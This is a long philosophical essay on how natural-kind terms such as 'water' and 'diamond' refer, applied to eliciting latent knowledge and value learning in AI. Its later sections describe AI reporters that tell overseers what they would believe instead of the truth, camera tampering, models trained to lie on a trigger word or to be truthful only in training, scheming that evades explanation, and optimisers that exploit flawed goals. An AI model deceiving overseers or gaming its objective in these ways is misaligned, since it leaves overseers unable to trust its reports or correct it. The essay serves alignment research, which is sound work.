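Both of the minerals called jade, nephrite and jadeite, are familiar. Carvers in China had worked nephrite for thousands of years before much jadeite reached them from Burma in the eighteenth century. If a carver's variable stood for a tough, translucent stone that takes a high polish, jadeite fitted it. On the simplest causal theory, jadeite was not jade, because people had baptised only nephrite. Yet the carvers came to call jadeite a kind of jade. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, describe a version of the causal theory that can allow for this, on which later "groundings" probably help to fix a word's reference, along with the first naming.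 If applying the word to a new stone counts as a grounding, regularly calling jadeite "jade" would eventually make it jade.

"Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but that alone doesn't make it ambiguous. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, distinguishes words with several related senses from words like "bank", whose meanings are unrelated. "Jade" may have only one sense. Someone with a jadeite ring and a nephrite bowl can say they own two pieces of jade, but someone who had visited a lender and a riverside would not say they had visited two banks.

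### Terms that science divides

Newton's word "mass" fits rest mass and relativistic mass about equally well. Hartry Field says in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that it partially refers to each. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither.

Newton gave mass two properties, and each of these quantities has only one of them. On Field's account, Newton's claim that momentum is mass times velocity is therefore neither true nor false. But the claim that a single quantity has both properties is false whichever quantity "mass" refers to. So Field can say that Newton's theory contained an error without deciding which quantity Newton was talking about.

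The latent-variable account can reach the same result for Newton, whose model relied on both properties, but it gives a different answer for an engineer who only ever used "mass" to calculate momentum. That engineer's variable would be closer to relativistic mass, even if the community's use of the word fitted neither quantity better than the other. Convergence would not determine which quantity the word refers to, because a physicist with an accurate model could use both.

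When kinds are nested, one candidate referent contains the other. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in ordinary water has an extra neutron. Chemists can make heavy water, in which nearly all the hydrogen atoms have the extra neutron. Heavy water freezes at almost 4 °C and kills a mammal if it replaces about half of the water in its body. Nobody knew about heavy water before the 1930s, so speakers had no beliefs about whether it was water.

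Chemistry does not give the externalist a single answer about whether "water" applies to heavy water. The heavier atoms are still hydrogen, so heavy water also has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom per molecule, and a chemist can use one kind for both liquids or a separate kind for each. *Water is not H2O* points out that externalists have often assumed a straightforward match between the kinds ordinary speakers recognise and the kinds scientists study. They need this match for chemists to be able to discover what "water" applies to.

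The philosopher Jussi Haukioja points out that externalists also need the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. The causal theory implies that water is whatever is the same substance as the samples, and chemists have found that the samples are H₂O, but neither claim implies this premise. Someone deciding whether heavy water is water also has to say how finely to distinguish structures. A gardener and a nuclear engineer might reasonably choose differently, and an accurate model would contain the information both need.

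### Terms with no kind behind them

Ancient and medieval writers described the catoblepas as a bull-like animal with a head too heavy to lift and a gaze that killed. The stories probably began with sightings of wildebeest. Nothing has a lethal gaze, so on the latent-variable account the word refers to nothing, like "ghost". But on a causal theory it may refer to wildebeest, because they are at the start of the causal chain behind the word.

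Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that both theories are right in a sense, because a kind term refers in some conversations to whatever its history leads back to, and in others to whatever fits the description associated with it. Their participants tended to reject the sentence "Catoblepas exist" but to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest". If the word had a single referent, one of these answers would have to be wrong. A critic could say that people accept the second sentence only as a short way of explaining where the stories came from.

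Racial terms raise the same issue. *Social Construction and Achieving Reference* discusses the view that words such as "race" refer to socially created categories that many people take to be natural kinds. If people's latent variable stands for a biological division that does not exist, the latent-variable account implies that the word refers to nothing. A causal theory lets the word refer to the social category that people have been dealing with. The paper accepts that using the causal theory this way raises special difficulties, but argues that defenders of this approach can answer them.

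### Kinds defined by use

Hidden nature seems to matter much less for chairs. If a chair has anything like a nature, it is presumably what the chair is for, and people already know that. In *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, Hampton, Storms and colleagues found that an artefact's current function affected how people categorised it more than its original purpose or appearance did.

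Putnam nevertheless extended his theory to artefacts. According to Cain's (2012) *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, Putnam held that speakers intend "pencil" to apply to whatever has the same nature as normal local pencils. He imagined the discovery that pencils were living organisms, and thought that people would still call them pencils. That may be right, but it doesn't show that something must have that nature to be a pencil. If factories then produced ordinary wooden pencils, most people would presumably call those pencils too.

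The accounts differ more often because of how other people use a word than because of a hidden nature. Suppose someone believes that a very wide armchair is a sofa. The armchair fits that person's latent variable for sofas, but Burge would say the person has a false belief about sofas, because others don't use the word that way. An accurate mind might have little reason to draw the line between armchairs and sofas where English speakers do, so convergence would not settle this disagreement.

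### What do people call water?

People do not decide whether to call a liquid "water" based only on how much H₂O they think it contains. In 1994, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate the H₂O content of various liquids. Their average estimate was higher for tea (91%) than for salt water (83%), so no minimum H₂O content could explain why people call salt water "water" but not tea.

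In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated most of Malt's experiments with Italian speakers and added a comparison with chemists. Groups of 22 or 23 people estimated the H₂O content of either liquids called water or similar liquids with other names. Laypeople's estimates averaged 69% for the waters and 51% for the other liquids, while chemists' averaged 96% and 68%. For both laypeople and chemists, the most typical waters were those they rated most central to human life. Laypeople's estimates of H₂O content did not help predict which waters they found typical, and chemists' estimates helped only slightly.

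In another experiment, 48 laypeople and 62 chemists judged whether sentences were acceptable. The two groups were equally willing to call the waters types of water, but chemists were more likely to accept that a liquid was "only partly water", even when its name included the word "water". Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that chemists have both an everyday idea of water and a stricter one based on its composition.

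These results count against the strict views that "water" applies only to pure H₂O or that it applies to anything with enough H₂O. They are weaker evidence against externalism. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied to Malt that tea is water too, but that people call it "tea" because this is more informative. An externalist could also say that water must be mostly H₂O but that its source or use matters as well. This would account for Chomsky's two cups, and XYZ would still not be water. Testing whether H₂O is necessary requires a liquid that people would use as water but that contains no H₂O.

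### Is a perfect lookalike the same kind?

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about gold, tigers or water. Half the stories described something that looked and behaved exactly like the familiar kind but had a different nature. For water, this was the liquid on Twin Earth. Participants then chose between saying that it was water, that it was not, and that it was water in one sense but, given what it really means to be water, not truly water in another. Among the 391 who passed two comprehension checks, the choices about lookalikes were:

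| Lookalike of | Yes in one sense, no in another | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

A plain "no" was never the most popular answer, although most philosophers had assumed everyone would give it. But the results for the other half of the stories, about things that differed from the familiar kind in both appearance and nature, are a reason for some caution about the first column. Between 15% and 25% of participants still chose the two-sense answer for these stories, although it is hard to see in what sense those things could belong to the kind. Some people may just prefer a qualified statement to a blunt one.

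In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the qualified answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the lookalikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there's a sense in which the lookalike belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that in another sense it does not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The setting also affected people's answers. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants about a university rule on materials for a science exam, and others about a town rule, such as one requiring approval for home pools. Those given the town rule were more willing to say the lookalike was water, gold or a tiger. The pattern was the same for genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at elite universities.

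Tobia and colleagues explain these results by extending the idea of dual-character concepts. A dual-character concept such as *scientist* has two sets of criteria, one of which is based on values. *Water* would also have two sets, one based on appearance and behaviour and the other on hidden nature.

On this reading, a person has two latent variables for water, one based on its appearance and one on its nature, and uses the same word for both. The variables almost always agree, since H₂O normally looks and behaves like water, so people rarely notice that there are two. On Twin Earth they disagree, and the latent-variable account would say that XYZ is water in the appearance-based sense but not in the nature-based sense. Externalism would be right about the nature-based sense. Other accurate minds would be more likely to share the nature-based variable, because the appearance-based one depends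 on what looks clear and tastes fresh to humans.

Tobia and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out other readings. "There's a sense in which it is water" might mean only that people can loosely call it water. Tobia and colleagues doubt this, because people give the same kind of answer about a mother who looks after her children only for show, and they don't mean that she is only loosely a mother. Participants might also have treated the liquid as a borderline case, as someone might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a sense. Or people might have a single standard that weighs appearance and nature differently in different settings, as they may weigh sugar and vitamins when deciding whether orange juice is healthy.

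The stories may also have influenced the answers. Each lookalike story ended with the statement that the difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". Externalists think hidden nature matters because it explains how things behave, but participants read that here it made no practical difference. A story in which the Twin Earth liquid damaged people's kidneys after ten years might have produced many more plain denials.

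### Do the results hold up?

Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues (2023), in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, presented 600 people with similar discoveries, including a water-like substance not made of H₂O, and used three sets of questions. The results fitted the view that hidden nature alone determines whether something belongs to the kind, rather than the view that such words have two senses.

Yet in the three experiments of *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja and others had earlier found that both appearance and hidden nature mattered. People's judgements were also gradual: the more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing they were to include it. This is awkward for externalists and internalists who expect a sharp boundary. It fits the view that people estimate a latent variable from several pieces of evidence. But a gradual estimate could still be about a kind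 with a sharp boundary, just as someone can be 70% sure that a number is prime.

This suggests another way for an externalist to explain why appearance matters. Participants might treat a sample's appearance as evidence of its hidden nature, as a doctor treats symptoms as evidence of a disease. *Against Arguments From Diagnostic Reasoning* (2023) argues that this probably won't explain the findings away. It explains Tobia and colleagues' first experiment especially poorly, because everyone in the main analysis had correctly answered a question about whether the lookalike had the same underlying structure or genes, so they didn't need to guess its nature from its appearance.

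Asking people whether something is water may not be the best method. Devitt and Porter prefer elicited production, which prompts people to use a term instead of asking for their intuitions about what it refers to. They tested a biological kind term this way and found that both descriptions and causal history help determine its reference. Participants also contradicted one another and themselves. Devitt and Porter conclude that no single theory fits every natural-kind term, and that some terms are probably descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some a mixture.

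Answers also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study by Machery and others in ten countries. The study used one story about an unfamiliar substance exactly like water and another about lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges. Indonesian and Indian participants relied on hidden nature more than Americans did in the lemon story, but less in the water story. People with more education tended to rely on it more, especially for water. The same person may therefore treat hidden nature as decisive for one kind and not for another.

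### What can these judgements establish?

In *Concepts and Reference*, Jylkkä (2008) uses judgements about possible cases to argue that concepts determine reference. One such case is a piece of gold that someone has heated until it turns to gas. To judge that "gold" refers to the gas is just to judge that the gas is gold, and people use their concepts to make such judgements. He then argues that judgements about possible cases must determine what a word refers to, because otherwise they would not be evidence for or against theories of reference.

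Jylkkä divides a natural-kind concept into two parts. The core is a belief that members of the kind share some hidden nature, whatever it may be. The other part consists of typical features or remembered examples that help people recognise members. Only the core determines reference, so people can be wrong when they call something a cat, as they would be if a well-made robot fooled them. Hidden nature therefore matters to the reference of *gold* because of the core belief in people's concept of gold, and it need not matter for a concept with a different core.

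Cain likewise stresses that, for Putnam, speakers' intentions make "water" a natural-kind term. Psychologists disagree about which things people, or at least children, think about in this way. Keil limits them to living things, Susan Gelman includes substances such as water, and Paul Bloom includes even coffee pots.

This brings the two accounts close together, since the core of Jylkkä's concept is much like a latent variable that stands for a hidden cause. But he infers too quickly that speakers' judgements determine what a word refers to because they are evidence of it. A thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature but doesn't determine it. Judgements about gold could likewise be good evidence of what "gold" refers to if speakers are usually sensitive to what does determine it, such as the word's history. Jylkkä might answer that a thermometer can be checked against other instruments,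 while it is unclear what could overrule speakers who knew all the facts and had thought carefully about them.

Few experiments come close to that. The graduate students in Tobia and colleagues' study took about three and a half minutes on average. Quick answers are still direct evidence about which variables people have, and so about what the latent-variable account implies. They are less direct evidence for an externalist, who also needs to know how the word's users have dealt with samples and whom they would defer to. In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, the philosopher Gabriel Segal doubts that psychologists need this extra information. He argues that they can explain how people think about water or tigers without assigning people's everyday concepts of them anything like a referent.

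Differences between people's answers are also hard to interpret. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, say it is far from clear what kind of variation would count against the view that people share externalist concepts. Suppose one person calls moissanite a sort of diamond and another says it isn't diamond. If both would accept a gemmologist's verdict about the crystal, they may share the concept and differ only in their first guesses. If the first person understands the verdict and still calls the stone a diamond, that is much better evidence of a different concept.

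## Which of these cases matter for eliciting what an AI knows?

The vault's owner needs to avoid a wrong answer about a theft, but doesn't need to know whether moissanite is a kind of diamond. A reporter may give a wrong answer because it was trained to say what people would believe, even though everyone who knew the facts would agree on the right answer. For other questions, the latent-variable account and externalism may imply different right answers. Better training could stop a reporter from copying people's mistakes, but it cannot settle which account of reference is correct.

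### Which changes to the stone are open to dispute?

The table gives the answers for four things that could happen in the vault.

| What happens | "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" | "Is it my diamond?" |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the stone and leaves a picture of it | No on both accounts | No on both accounts |
| A thief swaps it for another real diamond | Yes on both accounts | No on both accounts |
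| Over many years, something replaces its atoms with other carbon atoms | Yes on both accounts | The accounts may disagree |
| The AI turns it into a form of diamond that only the AI's physics distinguishes | The accounts may disagree | The accounts may disagree |

After the slow replacement, the answer to the second question depends on what *my diamond* refers to. On the latent-variable account, the diamond is still there if the owner's variable stands for an object that stays in place and keeps its shape, but on a causal theory it is gone if whoever first named the stone meant that particular piece of matter.

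For the last row, suppose the AI's physics divides diamond into two forms. Both pass every test the owner knows, but every stone people have mined is of the first form. The AI changes the owner's stone into the second form to make it stronger. The stone still fits the owner's variable, but an externalist may say it is no longer diamond if the two forms differ deeply enough to be different kinds.

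Christiano and colleagues consider only cases like the picture, and call this the "narrow" version of ELK. To show that a training method fails, they require an example in which the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. They list signs of knowledge but do not define it. One sign is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably correlates with the theft and improves the AI's predictions.

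They also suggest a way to protect the owner when the meaning of a word is in dispute, by asking why things look the way they do. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, if an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a plant. In the last two rows of the table, the reporter could tell the owner that something has been altering the stone, without taking a side on reference.

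Translation is still needed. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields represents the chair as changing at every moment, so it has to work out which changes a person would count as nothing happening. Christiano and colleagues also accept that the owner will miss some causes. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation if Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his brain nudge him towards 7. But if a machine in his brain makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, it would be wrong to say that he learned the answer at school, because that explanation is part of Alice's world model and is false.

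### Why might training produce a human simulator?

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on the cases that trainers can label correctly. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistakes. Even if every label is correct, something other than the labels has to favour the translator for training to produce it.

One candidate is simplicity. The trainers could choose the reporter that minimises

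(errors on the training questions) + λ × (length of the reporter's description)

where λ sets how much length counts. This seems to favour the translator at first. A human simulator has to contain a whole human world model and a way of drawing inferences in it, while a translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms.

The simulator's length depends only on the human model, but the translator's may grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human world model takes a billion bits to describe, and that the translator needs 100 bits for each of the predictor's variables that bear on diamonds. With a million such variables, the translator takes 100 million bits and is shorter than the simulator. With 100 million variables, it takes 10 billion bits and is longer. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the translator's length, but they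 do not claim that it will exceed the simulator's.

Penalizing computing time faces a similar objection, though they think it is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so a translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to start again from the video. But if the inferences in the human model are fairly easy, a translator for a huge predictor could still be slower than the simulator.

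They also consider rewarding reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished forecasting the video. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while a human simulator seems to need the final picture. Their counterexample is a competent robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that people will see nothing wrong before it works out whether the theft takes place, so a reporter rewarded for answering early will say that the diamond is safe.

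Better labels help up to a point. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the results using their knowledge of what they did. These labels penalise a reporter that imitates the people who were fooled, but not one that makes the best possible inferences within the human world model. Such a reporter would check for every trick a person could think of and miss only those that depend on things no person understands.

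The trainers could therefore try to improve the human model by searching for the changes that would give the best predictions. Ontology mismatch becomes a problem here because the best model might drop *diamond* and *robber*, or keep the names but change what they stand for. People could then no longer use the model to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues imagine, for example, an AI that forecasts society from alien principles about how ideas spread and never represents what any one person believes.

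### What would convergence buy?

If convergence holds in a strong form, the predictor has a single variable that tracks diamonds as the human concept does, and the translator needs little more than that variable's address. Picking out one variable from a trillion takes only about 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The translator's length would therefore hardly grow with the predictor, and the argument from complexity would fail.

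Weaker forms of convergence help much less with eliciting what an AI knows. The theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists under certain conditions, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. If the translation is longer than a human world model, a length penalty will select against it.

A short translation should also be easier to find. If each wrong variable matched a yes/no label half the time by chance, the chance that any of a trillion wrong variables matched 60 labels in a row would be at most about one in a million. But a predictor that has to forecast what people do may well have a variable for what they will believe about the diamond. That variable is the wrong one, yet it agrees with every label the trainers give, and its address is just as short. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in passing, when they raise the possibility of finding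 a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond".

Convergence can therefore shorten the human simulator as much as the direct translator, because representing people's beliefs helps any learner that deals with people make accurate predictions, just as representing stones does. To distinguish the simulator from the translator, trainers need cases in which people would be fooled but the trainers know the truth, such as staged robberies. Once training includes these cases, convergence does seem to help the translator. The remaining alternative is a reporter that makes ideal inferences within the human world model, and a predictor gains little from representing what an ideally careful person would conclude, because hardly anyone is that careful.

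People would also have to recognise the right translation when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video. They think the match between the code and everyday things might "click into place" much faster than people could have discovered the code. If natural abstractions are few and distinct, a wrong match would probably fail in some obvious way. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right match in any predictor, and they do not have one.

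If they had to protect the vault with little preparation, they would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan if even one of them reported tampering. These reporters might also expose disputes about reference, because reporters that had learned different translations of *diamond* would answer differently about an altered stone. The owner would not learn which translation was right, but would know to ask further questions.

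### Planning for the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not assume convergence. In its method, a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if that predictor is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. Methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find others, and researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. They consider it plausible that AIs will think in familiar terms, but don't think anyone knows enough to rely on it.

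Wentworth thinks some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is likely true, but in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he says his main disagreement with Christiano is about how easily people can check work they have delegated. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. He expects alignment research that people delegate to AIs to have similar unnoticed flaws.

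Several commenters reject this as an account of Christiano's views. One says Christiano thinks hiring is difficult precisely because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Another points out that checking a solution can be easier than producing one and still be hard. Wentworth replies that a single property that people cannot check is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it. His examples include whether an AI's notion of "human" or "dead" generalises the way ours does.

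That example shows why convergence would not be enough even on Wentworth's view. Convergence makes it likely that the AI has some notion close to *human*, but people would still have to establish that the reporter uses that notion and that it has the right boundary. A small difference between two concepts would show only in unusual cases, which are the hardest to check.

In practice, Wentworth narrows the problem much as ARC does. *ELK Thought Dump* quotes him setting aside natural-language questions, which he considers harder than the rest of the problem, and focusing on whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

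### Demski's attempts to define a translation

Demski wants a definition that covers everything people might ask, and tries several, starting with one based on causal structure. On this view, a mental model is like a scale model. A computer model of a hurricane stores air pressures in memory, and if someone changes one of them, the effects spread through the program roughly as they would through a real storm. To find where the predictor represents a diamond, we would look for a part of its computation whose causes and effects match those of the diamond in the human model. People can be wrong about causes, so Demski would average the mismatch over the causal models they find plausible, weighting each by how probable they think it is.

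This works for a program that simulates events in the order they happen, but it fails once the program draws inferences. Suppose the predictor receives an image of an empty pedestal at noon and infers that a thief came at eleven. The theft caused the pedestal to be empty, but in the computer the image of the pedestal caused the conclusion about the theft. Changing the stored conclusion would not change the stored image. Almost any capable predictor infers causes from evidence, so its computation will not have the same causal structure as the events it represents.

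Demski's next proposal compares the predictor's conclusions about causes, rather than its computation, with what people believe. The reporter must be able to answer questions and to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if, say, the diamond were gone. Trainers then check whether the reporter's answers before and after such changes fit together as the human model predicts. A simple human simulator would fail this test because it cannot alter the predictor's reasoning in this way.

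A more devious reporter would pass if it stored each supposition somewhere in the predictor, read it back when the next question arrived, and then worked out what a person would say given that supposition. Demski observes that this reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same place whatever the question, and asks whether trainers could use that to repair the proposal. Even a repaired version would need a way to interpret the predictor's conclusions in human terms, which is the original problem.

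Demski then turns to Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge, in which someone knows a truth if they believe it, would not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. Demski reads "would" in terms of probabilities rather than interventions. For example, a predictor that has seen someone push the first domino in a row, and knows that nothing will interfere, knows that the last domino will fall. If we intervened to hold the last domino up, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so a reading based on interventions would wrongly deny that it knew. Demski's version requires only that what the reporter says be highly correlated with the truth. That correlation has to hold after the system goes into use, since a human simulator's answers are also highly correlated with the truth during training.

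The correlation needs a probability distribution that covers both the predictor's computation and the facts people ask about. Demski calls such a distribution a third-person perspective. "Left" and "right" depend on where someone is facing, while "west" and "east" mean the same to everyone, and a third-person perspective is likewise a description into which different agents can translate their own. If t is a complete record of the predictor's computation and X is a claim such as "the diamond is gone", the reporter's answer is

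P(X | t)

For a small example with invented numbers, let t be a single unit that is either on or off. The chance of a theft is 1%, and the unit is on in 90% of cases with a theft and 5% of cases without one. If it is on, the chance that the diamond is gone is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

The calculation is easy, but whoever supplies the 90% and the 5% must consider all the ways the world might be, including worlds whose physics has no place for diamonds, and say in which of them "the diamond is gone" is true. As Demski recognises, they would have to solve an ontology translation problem before the third-person perspective could translate anything. The figures would also depend on which of the two accounts of reference they used. If some of those worlds contain stones that fit the owner's variable but differ in nature from the ones people have mined, an externalist would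 count fewer stones as diamonds.

Demski's last proposal is to let P be the probability distribution humans would have after thinking about the record t for as long as they like. He calls this "a bit absurd", because people who could read the record would not need a theory of how to do it. He still defends it as a standard, arguing that if another reporter did better for reasons people could come to understand, enough reflection would lead them to take its advice. If they could never understand its merits, they could never rationally trust it.

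This proposal makes the right answer depend on what people would conclude on reflection, much as Chalmers looks to speakers' judgements once they know the facts. It would settle the dispute about the altered stone if reflection led people to one answer. If people still disagreed, the proposal gives no reason to think the reporter has a single right answer to give.

### What has happened since 2021?

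In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since given up most of the report's approaches and looks instead for explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an early description of this work, proposes a way to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond "actually" remains in the vault from those in which it only appears to, through tampering or a fake. The method would learn what normally leads the predictor to forecast a picture of a diamond and flag any forecast that comes about differently.

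A detector of this kind doesn't need a translation of *diamond*. Like externalism, it ties the owner's concern to whatever produced the ordinary pictures, even if the owner could say very little about it. It also faces a version of the qua problem, because a new lamp and a good fake both change how the picture is produced, but the detector should flag only the fake.

Dangerous behaviour may also be too rare to show up in tests. If an AI misbehaves once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work on this problem, describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that any quantity random sampling can estimate can be estimated at least as well by an algorithm that uses a neural network's internal structure.

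In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, says ARC's plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. An explanation of why a model's answers were right in training might show, for example, that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

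*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out. It would need to cover any scheming by the AI while leaving out countless other details, even though neither the scheming nor those details contribute to the AI's performance. Someone who has returned to ARC replies that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

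Other researchers have run experiments on language models. According to EleutherAI, a research group with its own ELK project, the commonest approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks inside the model instead. It takes a question with the answer "yes" and the same question with the answer "no", and trains a small probe to turn the model's internal state for each into a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Without any labels, the probe minimises

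(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rewards the probe for being confident.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any firm and consistent opinion. Someone who is certain that the diamond is in the vault is also certain that "the diamond is gone" is false, so a probe that found a human simulator would score perfectly. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when they added a character's opinion to film reviews, the method tended to find that opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

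Supervised probes have done better. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and found that probes could usually still recover the right answer from the models' middle layers. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued that contrast-consistent search struggles with multi-step reasoning, and proposed a method that draws on tools for tracing a network's internal mechanisms. They target factual and reasoning knowledge that a model encodes but does not faithfully express.

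These experiments concern facts that people can state and, in most cases, check. None of them tests elicitation when the model and its users do not share the relevant concepts, although such a test may exist elsewhere. The chess study in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero comes closer, but it did not test whether a machine would answer truthfully using people's concepts.

Researchers could build such a test in a simulated vault, where they would know what had happened. They could give the predictor records that mix the positions of all the objects together, so that no input variable represented the stone alone. They could then train a reporter on cases that a simulated owner understood. Hidden thefts would show whether the reporter had learned to imitate the owner. Stones that fitted the owner's model but had a different hidden nature would show which of two possible concepts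 it had learned. The researchers should score the two kinds of case separately, because a reporter could detect every theft and still apply *diamond* to stones that an externalist would exclude.

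## Which of these cases matter for an AI that learns human values?

If a reporter misclassifies one stone in a thousand and the owner asks about stones at random, the owner gets one wrong answer in a thousand. An AI that acts on human values selects the cases it meets, because it compares possible futures and brings about the one that scores best. If misclassified stones are the easiest way to score well, it will fill the vault with them. In value learning, an AI infers what people value instead of following a formula they wrote, and its version of each human concept becomes part of its goal.

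### An optimiser chooses its own cases

Suppose an AI has to fund whichever of 100 proposals helps the most people, and it might use either of two versions of the concept *person*. The strict version includes only human beings, while the loose version includes anything that talks and behaves like one. The two versions agree on 99 of the proposals, which help 1 person, 2 people, and so on up to 99. The last proposal spends the money on 10,000 chatbots that say they are happy. It helps 10,000 people under the loose version and none under the strict version.

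If someone picks a proposal at random and asks the AI how many people it would help, the loose version has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer. But an AI that maximises the loose count will always fund the chatbots.

The damage depends on how hard the AI searches. If it looks at k proposals drawn at random and funds the one with the highest loose count, it helps on average

(1 − k/100) × 100k / (k + 1)

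human beings. The first factor is the chance that the chatbots are not among the k proposals, and the rest is the average size of the best ordinary proposal.

| Proposals the AI considers | Chance that it funds the chatbots | Human beings helped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 9 | 9% | 81.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 49.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

Considering nine proposals is best. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind, Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under a mild condition, however little information designers can give an AI about what they want, some imperfect goal will do better than behaviour that ignores their wishes, as long as the AI pursues that goal weakly enough.

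They also prove a lower bound on the information that designers must supply if the AI optimises without limit. In bits, it is

D / p

Here D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what an AI would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the highest probability with which a capable AI could bring about any single outcome it aimed for. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designers need at least 4 billion bits.

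The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Shared concepts would break this assumption, because someone who values diamonds values them in millions of different scenes. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. If a capable AI could reach such a group half the time, the bound in the example would fall to 8 bits. They doubt that generalisation helps this much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for outcomes that resemble each other in detail, but less convincing for outcomes that share only an abstraction, since an AI can make someone happy in many unrelated ways. Convergence would weaken the theorem's argument for catastrophe if it covered the concepts that people's values depend on.

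### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The chatbots are a case of extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for a very high score leads to situations where the score no longer tracks the goal.

This can happen because a learner simplified the relationship between score and goal, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. It can also happen because the relationship changes in new situations. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for. *Person* could go wrong in both ways. For most of history, practically everything that could hold a conversation was human, so a learner could treat the two as the same without making mistakes. Then cheap chatbots made it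 common for things that aren't human to hold conversations.

Tampering with the vault's camera is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the AI sets the measure directly. Better sensors would help against tampering but not against the chatbots, because everyone may already know exactly what the AI funding the chatbots has bought.

Testing the AI on ordinary cases may not reveal the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs:

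| Output | How often the model produces it | How acceptable it is | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Training that maximises reward will make the model produce the worst output all the time, because that output has the highest reward, even though the correlation between reward and acceptability in these figures is about 0.88.

Optimisation doesn't make every error harmful. If the loose version had counted the chatbots as only 50 people, the AI would still have funded the proposal that helps 99. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states the general condition in terms of tails, or how common extreme values are. Strong optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful.

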